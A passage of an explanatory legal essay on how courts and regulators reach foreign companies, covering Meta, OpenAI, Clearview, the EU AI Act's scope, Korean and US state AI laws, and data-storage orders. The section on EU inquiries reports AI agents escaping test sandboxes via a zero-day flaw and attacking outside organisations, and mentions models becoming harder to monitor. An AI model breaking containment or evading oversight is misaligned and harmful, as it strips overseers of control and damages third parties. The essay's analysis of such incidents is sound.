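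Meta then asked the US Supreme Court whether a "forum-agnostic" business model, one that treats every place alike, could be enough for specific jurisdiction (SCOTUSblog, *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Vermont*). In May 2026 the Court declined, without giving reasons, to hear the appeal (Fortune, 2026). The refusal leaves the Vermont ruling in place without endorsing it, so the disagreement among American courts continues.

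### Canada's real and substantial connection

Canadian courts require a "real and substantial connection" between a dispute and the province where someone sues. A judge first looks for a recognised connecting factor, such as a defendant who carries on business in the province, a wrong committed there, or a contract made there that is connected with the dispute. Any of these creates a presumption that the court has jurisdiction, but the defendant can rebut it by showing that the connection is too weak.

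The rebuttal step can decide a case. In July 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a claim by Duncan Sinclair, an Ontario man injured in a water taxi in Venice. Part of the trip had been arranged through an Ontario credit card service, according to the court's *Case in Brief* (2025). The law firm Torys (2025) reports that the judges ruled five to four that Ontario courts had no jurisdiction over the Italian companies. The card contract was made in Ontario, but the majority thought it had too little to do with the accident.

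Ontario judges have been similarly cautious about taking jurisdiction based on a website. *Collective Redress and Class Actions* (Gadsden, Pirie and colleagues, 2025) describes a ruling that a real and substantial connection to Ontario was still required even though the platform was accessible worldwide.

OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, failed to keep a lawsuit out of Ontario's courts. A group of Canadian news publishers, including the Toronto Star's owner and the Globe and Mail, sued it there for copyright infringement, unjust enrichment and breach of contract, alleging that it had misused their articles. According to Castanet's *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*, OpenAI argued that it had no presence in Ontario, did no business there, and had collected web pages and trained its models elsewhere.

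On 7 November 2025, the Ontario Superior Court found that it had jurisdiction over six OpenAI companies (Wolanski and Taillieu, *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*). According to Sookman (2025), the court relied on three connecting factors: some of the companies carried on business in Ontario, some had arguably infringed copyright there, and contracts connected with the dispute were made there.

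At this stage, the publishers needed only to show a good arguable case based on their allegations. The judge left open how far Canada's Copyright Act applies outside the country, so OpenAI could still win by arguing that it did the copying abroad, but it would have to make that argument in Ontario. As of July 2026, Geist (2026) described the suit as having survived the jurisdictional challenge.

### Clearview AI

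OpenAI had business in Ontario, and Shopify had merchants in California. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, had pictures of British people but no British customers when Britain's data protection regulator fined it.

Clearview's software searches the public internet, including social media, for photographs of faces. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, it converts each face into a facial vector, a set of numbers that describes its features, and stores the vector in a database with the image and related information. A customer who uploads a photograph of a stranger can find other pictures of that person, which may show where they have been and with whom. Clearview's customers were foreign police forces and other government agencies.

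In May 2022 the Information Commissioner, who runs the regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators' decisions, and won in October 2023.

Clearview won because its customers were foreign governments, not because it was abroad. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in Britain, since its customers used the database for that purpose. But the GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, and the tribunal put the policing and security work of foreign governments in that category. It then extended the exemption to Clearview as well. Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* describes Clearview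 as outside the law's material scope, meaning the activities it covers, rather than its territorial scope.

The Commissioner appealed to the Upper Tribunal, which reversed the decision on 6 October 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that the tribunal accepted three of the Commissioner's four grounds and held that Clearview, a private company, did not escape British data protection law by serving foreign governments.

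The Upper Tribunal also interpreted monitoring broadly, holding that it does not require anyone to watch a person actively, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Storing information so that someone might later use it to profile a person can be enough, according to Mondaq. The judges agreed with the lower tribunal, though for different reasons, that one company's processing can be related to monitoring by another. Clearview therefore could not escape the law by arguing that it only ran a search engine and that the police did the monitoring.

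The fine is not yet final. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide Clearview's objections to the fine and the notice themselves. In December 2025 it also gave Clearview permission to take the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal.

Regulators in the EU had already taken the Commissioner's side. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview is not publicly known to have paid any of this €90.5 million. In 2023 the French authority demanded another €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it was complying with the original decision. Clearview called the Dutch fine unenforceable and said that it had no customers or place of business in the EU. That was a poor defence under the monitoring test, which requires neither, but the regulators may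 indeed have little chance of collecting the money.

### Can a company choose a country's law by doing nothing?

Shopify and Meta both relied on the idea that a company that treats every place alike has not chosen any particular place's law. The idea is worth taking seriously because, if a few visitors were enough, anyone who started a forum would have to answer to courts all over the world, much as Johnson and Post feared. A targeting test lets owners control which countries' courts they answer to, because they can decide whether to price in a country's currency or advertise there.

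The argument that a site's foreign visitors are there by accident is much weaker once the owner knows who is visiting and earns money from them. 4chan, for instance, offered advertisers access to the roughly 1.4 million British visitors it claimed each month, and it did not need to build anything special for those visitors to profit from them.

A rule based only on whether a site's owner knows it has local users would cover nearly every site, because almost any owner can find out from server logs roughly where visitors are. Earning money regularly from a substantial number of local users is a better test, and closer to what *Hustler* was doing in New Hampshire. It would cover 4chan and Meta, but not a hobby forum with 140 British members and no advertising. The test is harder to apply to software suppliers, because they often earn their money from a merchant in one country while handling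 data about a shopper in another.

European law has adopted this reasoning only in part. It covers a company that offers services only if the company shows some intention to serve the country, as the Zurich university example illustrates, but it covers a company that monitors people even without that intention. Where a law requires no targeting, as with the Online Safety Act's test of user numbers, a company can argue that it did nothing special as a criticism of the law but not as a defence.

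### The example company with and without pounds

The hosting provider that left London for the United States still has 1 million monthly users in Britain, who bring in £2 million a year. Suppose that it has kept its .co.uk address, charges British subscribers in pounds and sells advertising space directly to British firms. In a second version, it moves to a .com address, charges everyone in dollars and leaves its advertising to an American network that fills the space automatically. The signs from *Pammer*, which also guide the offering test in the UK GDPR, would apply as follows:

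| Sign | With pounds and UK advertisers | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English, also the company's own: no weight | The same |
| Currency | Pounds: evidence of targeting | Dollars: no weight |
| Domain ending | .co.uk: evidence of targeting | .com: little weight for an American company |
| Advertising | Sells British users' attention to British firms: evidence of targeting | Sold through a network: weak evidence |
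| Offering test in the UK GDPR | Met | Doubtful |

When the judges in *Pammer* counted advertising as a sign of targeting a country, they had in mind a trader that pays to attract foreign customers. Here, British firms pay the company for advertising space. But to sell them that space, the company has to tell them about its British users, which is the kind of evidence Ofcom used against 4chan.

In the second version, the company could argue that its site is merely reachable from Britain, but this would help only with the offering test. The monitoring test may still bring the company under the UK GDPR if the advertising network follows users from site to site to choose which ads to show them. In both versions, a judge who reasoned as the Ninth Circuit did in *Briskin* would probably accept jurisdiction over a claim about British users' data if the company knew where those users were and made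 money from the data. The Online Safety Act would also apply in both versions.

The second version could also be expensive. If the change halved its British revenue, the company would lose £1 million a year, twice the cost of complying with British law. To avoid the monitoring test as well, it would have to give up personalised advertising.

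## How AI laws reach developers based elsewhere

The EU's AI Act of 2024 can bind a company that has no users in Europe. Laws on hosting and personal data mostly depend on where a service's users are, whereas the AI Act depends on where a company supplies its product and, in some cases, on where other people use the output. A developer can therefore come under the Act because of what a customer does.

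The Act has separate rules for models and systems. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks and be built into many products. An AI system is the finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Whoever develops a model or system and supplies it under their own name is its provider, even if they charge nothing. An organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer.

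### The clauses of Article 2

Article 2(1) lists the people and companies the Act covers. These clauses matter most to a company abroad:

- Clause (a) covers providers that place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put systems into service there, wherever the provider is based.
- Clause (b) covers deployers that are established or located in the EU.
- Clause (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their system is used in the EU.

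The other clauses cover importers, distributors, manufacturers that sell AI with their own products, the EU representatives of foreign providers, and people in the EU whom a system affects.

Clause (a) works like toy safety rules. A factory in Shenzhen has to meet European standards for the toys it sells in Europe, whether or not it has an office there. Clause (c) is much more unusual, but it mentions only systems, so a developer whose model is built into someone else's product is subject to the rules for models only if the model itself counts as being on the EU market.

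### A job in Paris

Schrepel illustrates clause (c) with a Californian company that sells résumé-screening software to an employer in Texas. The software runs on American servers and the employer pays in dollars. The employer uses the software's scores to fill a post in its Paris office.

The Californian company's only customer is in Texas, so it has not placed anything on the EU market and clause (a) does not apply. The company is covered by clause (c) because its scores helped to decide who got a job in Paris. Clause (c) also covers the Texan employer as a deployer, and its Paris office may bring it under clause (b).

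It is less clear whether the Californian company had to know about Paris for the Act to apply. Clause (c) requires only that someone uses the output in the EU. But recital 22, in the Act's preamble, refers to output "intended" to be used there, and gives the aim as stopping European companies from avoiding the Act by sending work abroad. Suppose the contract forbade the employer to use the software for jobs in Europe, and the employer ignored it. The clause's wording would cover the Californian company, but the recital's probably would not.

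EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, not to override clear ones, which favours the wider reading. But a company cannot prepare for a law if it has no way of knowing that the law applies to it, so a court would probably require at least that the company could have foreseen the use in Europe. The Texan employer could not argue that the use was unforeseeable, because it knows where its own office is.

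The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Its provider must manage risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible, and the deployer must monitor it and tell applicants about it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's quarterly review, *European Digital Compliance*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other uses in the same annex. If the Texan employer fills its Paris post in March 2027, neither company will have to meet these duties.

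From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sole charge of some systems built on a model from the same corporate group. Morrison Foerster lists no change to the Act's territorial scope among the main amendments. The Omnibus thus gave many foreign companies more time but did not release them from the Act.

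### When a model is on the EU market

Whether the Act applies to a model depends almost entirely on "placing on the market", which the Act defines as first making a model available on the EU market. Making it available means supplying it, paid or free, for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this definition. As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause large-scale harm.

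A developer can place a model on the market by selling access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It can also offer the model through a cloud service, upload it to a public site for download, install it on a customer's machines, or build it into a chatbot or phone app. Each of these counts only if someone in the EU can get the model. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, notes that the draft's examples did not consistently mention the EU market.

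Free downloads are harder to classify. A developer in Toronto who uploads a model to a public site makes it reachable from Europe, like any website. The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's manual on product rules, under which an online offer counts as being on the EU market if it targets buyers there. The targeting test that courts developed for hotels and shipping companies may therefore matter for AI models too. A developer relying on this test should avoid European prices and customer support, and should not assume that a court will treat a popular model as reaching Europe by accident.

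A provider that puts a model on the EU market must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before the model goes on the market, unless an exemption for open-source models applies. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

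### When someone else brings the model in

A developer's model can reach the EU market even if the developer never deals with Europe. Suppose a Canadian developer licenses a model to a Japanese company, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in Germany. Under the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the app does, and the Canadian developer is the model's provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU. If it does, the Japanese company becomes the provider.

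| How the model reaches Germany | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| The developer sells access directly to German customers | The developer |
| The developer supplies a German company, which builds an app | The developer |
| The developer supplies a Japanese company, which sells its app in Germany | The developer |
| The same, but the developer has clearly excluded the EU | The Japanese company |

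The guidelines do not prescribe specific wording for the exclusion. A licence term that forbids all use in the EU would presumably be enough on paper, but it would be less convincing if the developer kept helping a customer whose product it knew was on sale in Germany.

The rule requires the Japanese company to document how another company trained the model and to summarise material it has never seen. It probably cannot comply without the developer's help, so a careful company would either leave the model out of its European product or negotiate for the information.

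The Japanese company might also challenge the rule. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The company only bought a licence to the model and neither developed it nor had it developed. The Commission's solution closes an obvious loophole but stretches the definition, and the guidelines acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

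A company that modifies a model can also become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's rough threshold is whether the modification uses a third of the computation that went into the original. Ordinary adaptation, known as fine-tuning, will rarely reach it. If training a model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴, and a company that fine-tunes the model with 10²⁰ operations uses a ten-thousandth of that.

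### Models used only inside a foreign company

The EU's AI Act may not apply at all to a developer in California that trains a very capable model and never releases it, even if the developer's own researchers use the model to write code and run experiments. Yet if the model escaped the developer's control, it could attack computers in Europe as easily as computers in California.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. This would fit a university's model of proteins better than a model a company hopes to profit from. Article 2(8) is wider, and excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

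Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights are unaffected. Conversely, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to such a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

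If the Californian developer used its unreleased model to check every answer from a chatbot it sold in Germany, the model would arguably be essential to the chatbot. If researchers used the model only to test ideas, it probably would not be. Companies commonly use an internal model to write much of the software for a commercial product, which falls between these two cases, and the guidelines do not explain how much help makes a model essential. It is also unclear whether the product has to be on sale in the EU. Orrick describes all the final examples as tied to the EU market, but the one on internal use mentions the EU only in connection with people's rights.

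The Commission has some good arguments for a wide reading, under which internal use can trigger the duties. The exception in recital 97 would otherwise be pointless, and the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Some duties also begin before release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also assess risks from developing the model, not only from selling it.

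The opposing argument relies on the binding articles. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and a company that uses its own model supplies it to nobody. The legislators knew how to cover a company's own use, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for that purpose. But clause (a) applies that term only to systems, and even then the use must be in the EU.

On balance, the narrow reading is stronger for a model that a company keeps to itself abroad, and the wide reading is stronger for one it later sells in Europe, since the provider then has to account for risks that arose during development. As a result, a developer that finds its model too dangerous to sell may have fewer duties under the Act than one that sells a safer model. This is hard to defend on safety grounds, and the EU would probably have to amend the Act to fix it.

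### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The question became practical in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from two American developers left their test environments. An agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as running programs and opening websites. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models broke out of environments meant to keep them off the internet and got into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They used a zero-day flaw, a weakness the software's makers did not yet know about, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

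The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. It can demand documents and information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, and a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. (For AI systems, national authorities impose most fines. The ceiling is generally also 3% or €15 million, but it rises to 7% or €35 million for banned practices.)

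The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign AI providers in the EU. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies that received them.

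By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

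Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents, because the models were not yet on the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both sides, citing Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

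An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, which operates globally. The incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for having a law on escapes, but it does not show that the AI Act covers them. Under the effects doctrine, the EU could certainly regulate foreign experiments that damage computer systems in Europe. But most duties in the AI Act depend on supplying a model, which requires more than having an effect on the market, and OpenAI was not supplying anything when its agent broke into Hugging Face.

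The Commission might have a stronger argument that the escape counts as real-world testing, which Article 2(8) does not exclude from the Act. An agent attacking another company's servers is plainly no longer in a laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well either.

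A better argument concerns risk assessment. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If OpenAI or Anthropic later sold the same model in the EU, the Commission could ask whether the company had properly assessed the danger of an escape before selling it there, and would not have to show that the escape itself placed anything on the market. The argument would be much weaker if the company never sold the model.

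Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

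Neither company could have avoided the problem by moving, since both are already based in the United States. Only the timing of the incidents might protect them. Other laws may also apply to an escape. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

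### South Korea's effects test

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a simpler rule. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This is close to the effects doctrine and can cover a company with no office in Korea.

Korea's rule would fit the Commission's virus comparison better than the EU's own Act does, because an attack on a Korean company's computers is easily described as an effect in Korea. But even if the law applied, a court would still have to find a duty that an accidental escape had broken. The Korean duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with generative AI, mostly concern companies that offer AI products and services. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations have further safety duties.

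Korea claims broader authority than the EU over companies abroad, but its fines are much smaller. The maximum is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A large foreign developer that ignored the law would risk more from bad publicity in Korea, or from losing Korean customers who did not want an uncooperative supplier, than from the fine.

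### California, New York and leaving a state

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It regulates frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about a new model when they release it and report certain serious safety incidents to the state. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation by one of these larger developers.

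The Californian law expressly covers a developer's internal use of its models. The EU's rules for models do not, and the EU's lawyers are arguing about whether they apply to it. Under the Californian law, a large developer must assess the risk that a model used by its own staff will get around human oversight. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

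The definition of a frontier developer does not mention California, so it would still cover a developer that moved its headquarters and laboratories to Texas. But California could enforce the law against that developer only if the developer had some connection to the state. American courts generally presume that a state's statutes do not apply to conduct wholly outside the state, and the Constitution limits how far a state may interfere with interstate trade.

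Those limits are weaker than they may sound. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, though nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states. By the same reasoning, California can probably set conditions for developers that sell AI services to Californians. A developer in Texas with millions of Californian subscribers would struggle to argue that it had left the state's market. It would have a better case against California regulating a model it used only in Texas and didn't sell to anyone.

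New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It expressly applies to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A company that moved its researchers from Manhattan to New Jersey would therefore still be covered if New Yorkers used its model. If it also stopped offering the model in New York, it would probably escape the law but lose its customers there.

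| Law | What ties a developer elsewhere to it | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Placing a model on the EU market | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Effects on the Korean market or users | 30 million won |
| California's SB 53 | Training a frontier model, with no stated link to the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A frontier model developed, deployed or operating partly in the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

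Congress could free developers from both states' rules without their having to move, because federal law can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. But in July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order itself cannot cancel those laws, because only Congress or the courts can.

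The politics have since become less favourable to pre-emption. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A new Congress might still replace the states' rules with national ones, but it is unlikely to abolish state regulation and put nothing in its place.

### The example company adds a chatbot

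Suppose the hosting provider that left London for the United States adds a chatbot. It buys access to a general-purpose model from an American developer and offers the chatbot to all its users, including the 250,000 in Ireland.

The company is now the provider of an AI system on the EU market. Since 2 August 2026, it has had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. As with the other EU laws, moving abroad does not change this duty. Britain has no general AI law and leaves AI mainly to existing regulators. The Californian and New York laws do not apply to the company because it has not trained a frontier model.

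For a company that offers a chatbot in Ireland using an American developer's model, the terms of the licence matter much more than the company's address. If the developer has not excluded the EU, it is the provider of the model and must document it. If the licence does exclude the EU, the company has broken its contract by offering the chatbot in Ireland and, under the Commission's guidelines, has become the provider of a model it did not train.

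This could greatly increase the possible fine. If a small company fails to tell users about the chatbot, the maximum fine is the lower of 3% of turnover and €15 million, which is £600,000 for a company with revenue of £20 million. For model providers, the maximum is the higher figure, so the company could face a fine of up to €15 million, roughly two-thirds of its annual revenue. The Commission would have to keep any fine proportionate and would probably set it far below that, but the company should read the licence before it switches the chatbot on in Ireland.

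## What changes when the servers, data or training move abroad

The hosting provider that left London moved its company, staff and servers together. A company can also stay where it is and move only part of its operations. It can run its service on servers in another country. It can move its stored data, often just by choosing a different region in its cloud provider's settings. An AI developer can train a model on computers abroad and bring only the finished model home. Each of these moves frees a company from different laws, though people call all three "going offshore".

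| What moves | What the company usually escapes | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Local search and seizure of the equipment, local rules for data centres | Laws that depend on users, targeting or an office |
| Stored data | Searches of local premises for the data | Orders to anyone within reach who controls the data, and data protection law |
| Training | Local copyright law on the copying done in training | Rules for models sold in the country, and claims about what the model produces there |

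### The law of the server

In September 2025, Preston Byrne, in *The Law of the Webserver is the Law of the Website*, argued that moving the machines matters far more than this. Byrne is an American lawyer who represents 4chan in its lawsuit against Ofcom in a US federal court. Byrne's one-line version is "The law of the server is the law of the (web)site", and the argument behind it has four premises:

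1. A country's laws stop at its borders, so a legal notice from one country does not bind people in another.
2. A country that wants its orders to count in the United States must send them through a treaty. In civil cases this is the Hague Service Convention, and in criminal cases it is a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), under which states collect evidence for each other. An email from a regulator is not enough.
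3. Even an order that arrives through a treaty has no force in the United States if it conflicts with the Constitution.
4. A site's hosting and editing happen where its machines and staff are. Foreigners who open the site do not connect it to their own countries.

Byrne has good evidence for the second and third premises, which are about the power to enforce, including a 2025 ruling that two American companies need not obey Brazilian orders sent outside treaty channels. Byrne also points out that Germany has never managed to enforce its law on online hate speech against Gab, an American social network, and quotes the London law firm Taylor Wessing, which thought a win for 4chan could make the GDPR and the Digital Services Act harder to enforce.

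The first premise is much weaker because it confuses the power to make rules with the power to enforce them, which the judges in the *Lotus* case kept separate. The GDPR applies wherever a company processes the data, and none of the three conditions in the Online Safety Act mentions a server. Ofcom relied on this in letters to 4chan that Byrne published in *The Ofcom Files* (2025). According to a summary of the letters by the British blogger Alec Muffett, Ofcom replied that the Act expressly lets it investigate and penalise providers to protect people in the UK. Katten's *A (Byrne &) Storm is Brewing* warned American companies not to ignore the Act's international reach.

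Europe once had a rule closer to Byrne's. Under the equipment test in the 1995 Data Protection Directive, a foreign company could sometimes escape the law by removing its machines. The EU dropped that test in the GDPR.

The United States does not follow Byrne's rule when the servers are abroad. In the late 1990s Jay Cohen, an American, ran a betting company in Antigua, where the business was legal. FBI agents in New York opened accounts and placed bets by telephone and over the internet. Cohen argued that the betting took place in Antigua, but a federal court convicted him under American gambling law, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2001. In 2011 federal prosecutors brought a case against PokerStars, an online poker company based on the Isle of Man, for taking American players. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $731 million, part of it to customers of a failed rival.

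Byrne could answer that the First Amendment protects speech but not gambling. That distinction is fair, but it rests on the Constitution rather than the server's location. Byrne makes a similar distinction, noting that Telegram, a messaging company that Germany also fined, has no operations in the United States and therefore no American constitutional protection.

The fourth premise also depends on the facts. 4chan promoted its British audience to advertisers, which ties it to Britain more closely than if British people had merely happened to find it. Many sites also have no single server location, because they use content delivery networks, which keep copies of pages on machines in dozens of countries so that the pages load faster. If a site had to follow the law of every country where one of those machines is located, a popular site would be under more laws than it is now.

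Byrne's rule therefore correctly predicts that American courts are unlikely to help a foreign regulator punish an American site for lawful speech. It is a poor guide for people who run sites from other countries. If a forum owner lives in Berlin and rents a server in Texas, the forum's pages are out of the German police's reach, but the police can still arrest the owner.

### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

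Orders for stored data raise the same problem more clearly, because the police usually want a copy of the data, not the machine that holds it. In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a suspect in a drug case. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were on a server in Dublin.

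Microsoft decided where to store customers' emails based partly on the country they gave when they signed up, but it did not check their answers. It accepted that its staff in the United States could retrieve emails stored in Ireland without anyone going there. Microsoft and the US government disagreed about whether retrieving them would be a search in Dublin or only a disclosure in the United States.

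A district judge agreed with the government, but in July 2016 a federal appeals court in New York sided with Microsoft. The 1986 law on stored messages did not mention data abroad, so the judges presumed that it applied only within the United States. They also thought the invasion of privacy would take place in Dublin, where Microsoft would fetch the emails.

Under this reasoning, a suspect in New York could put emails beyond an ordinary warrant by claiming to live in Ireland. The reasoning fit Google's system even less well, because that system moved data between countries automatically and sometimes split one file among several places. Google could not always tell which country held a file, so the police would not have known which government to ask for help. In February 2017, a magistrate judge in Philadelphia ordered Google to hand over the data even though it had relied on the Microsoft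 ruling.

The US Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018, but Congress settled the question the next month by passing the CLOUD Act. A provider under American jurisdiction must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether or not it is stored in the United States. The government obtained a new warrant for the Dublin emails, and in April the Court dismissed the case because nothing was left to decide.

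Suppose a German company, worried about American investigators, moves its customer records from Microsoft's data centre in Virginia to the one in Frankfurt. An American warrant can still cover the records, because Microsoft controls both data centres. To protect the records, the company would have to use a provider that American courts cannot reach, or encrypt them with a key that Microsoft does not hold.

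The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements with other governments that allow American providers to give the contents of messages directly to foreign police, which American law otherwise generally forbids. Under an agreement in force since October 2022, British authorities investigating serious crime can send orders directly to American providers, but they may not target Americans or people in the United States.

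### Canada and OVHcloud

Canadian police have tried to get data from a foreign company without such an agreement. On 19 April 2024 an Ontario court ordered the French cloud provider OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary to produce account data linked to four IP addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The police wanted subscriber details and metadata about communications, but not the contents of messages.

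OVHcloud replied that the parent company did not operate in Canada, that the subsidiary did not control the data, and that French law forbade the parent to hand it over. France's "blocking statute", which dates from 1968 and was strengthened in 2022, bans French companies from giving economically sensitive information to foreign authorities except through official channels. According to heise online's *Canadian Court*, those responsible face up to six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000 for each violation.

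The French economy ministry warned in two letters that answering the Canadian police directly would be illegal. The justice ministry promised to deal quickly with a request made through official channels, and OVHcloud had already preserved the data.

Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies on 25 September 2025. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a commentary by a Canadian lawyer on privacylawyer.ca, sets out her reasoning. The subsidiary had once helped the police with an address in Germany and could arrange for data to be preserved, enough to show "possession or control". The parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because OVHcloud ran data centres there and its website presented it as one global business. The judge saw no real risk that France would prosecute, since France rarely enforced the statute, and held that the police could use a court order instead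 of the treaty.

The commentary is by a lawyer who advises companies on such orders and objects to nearly every step. The idea of a virtual presence comes from *Brecknell*, a 2018 case about the classified advertising site Craigslist. Craigslist had told the police it would comply if they obtained an order, whereas OVHcloud's parent had refused. The lawyer also argues that passing on a request to a parent company is cooperation rather than control, and that Canadian subsidiaries will now be wiser to refuse all help.

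The finding about OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary looks weak. Microsoft's American staff could fetch the Dublin emails themselves, whereas court documents obtained by heise online indicate that the subsidiary has no technical access to its parent's data. If the subsidiary has to ask the parent for the data and the parent can refuse, it is hard to see how the subsidiary controls it.

The order against the parent is a closer question, and depends on what kind of power a court uses when it orders a company abroad to produce something. The commentary treats this as enforcement on French territory, which would need France's consent or at least clear authority from the Canadian Parliament. But a judge who orders a company to act, and punishes it only in Canada if it does not, is not sending officials to France. Judge Gomez's order to Yahoo worked the same way. A Quebec court had earlier accepted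 a similar order for Snapchat data stored in California and inaccessible from Canada, according to McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*.

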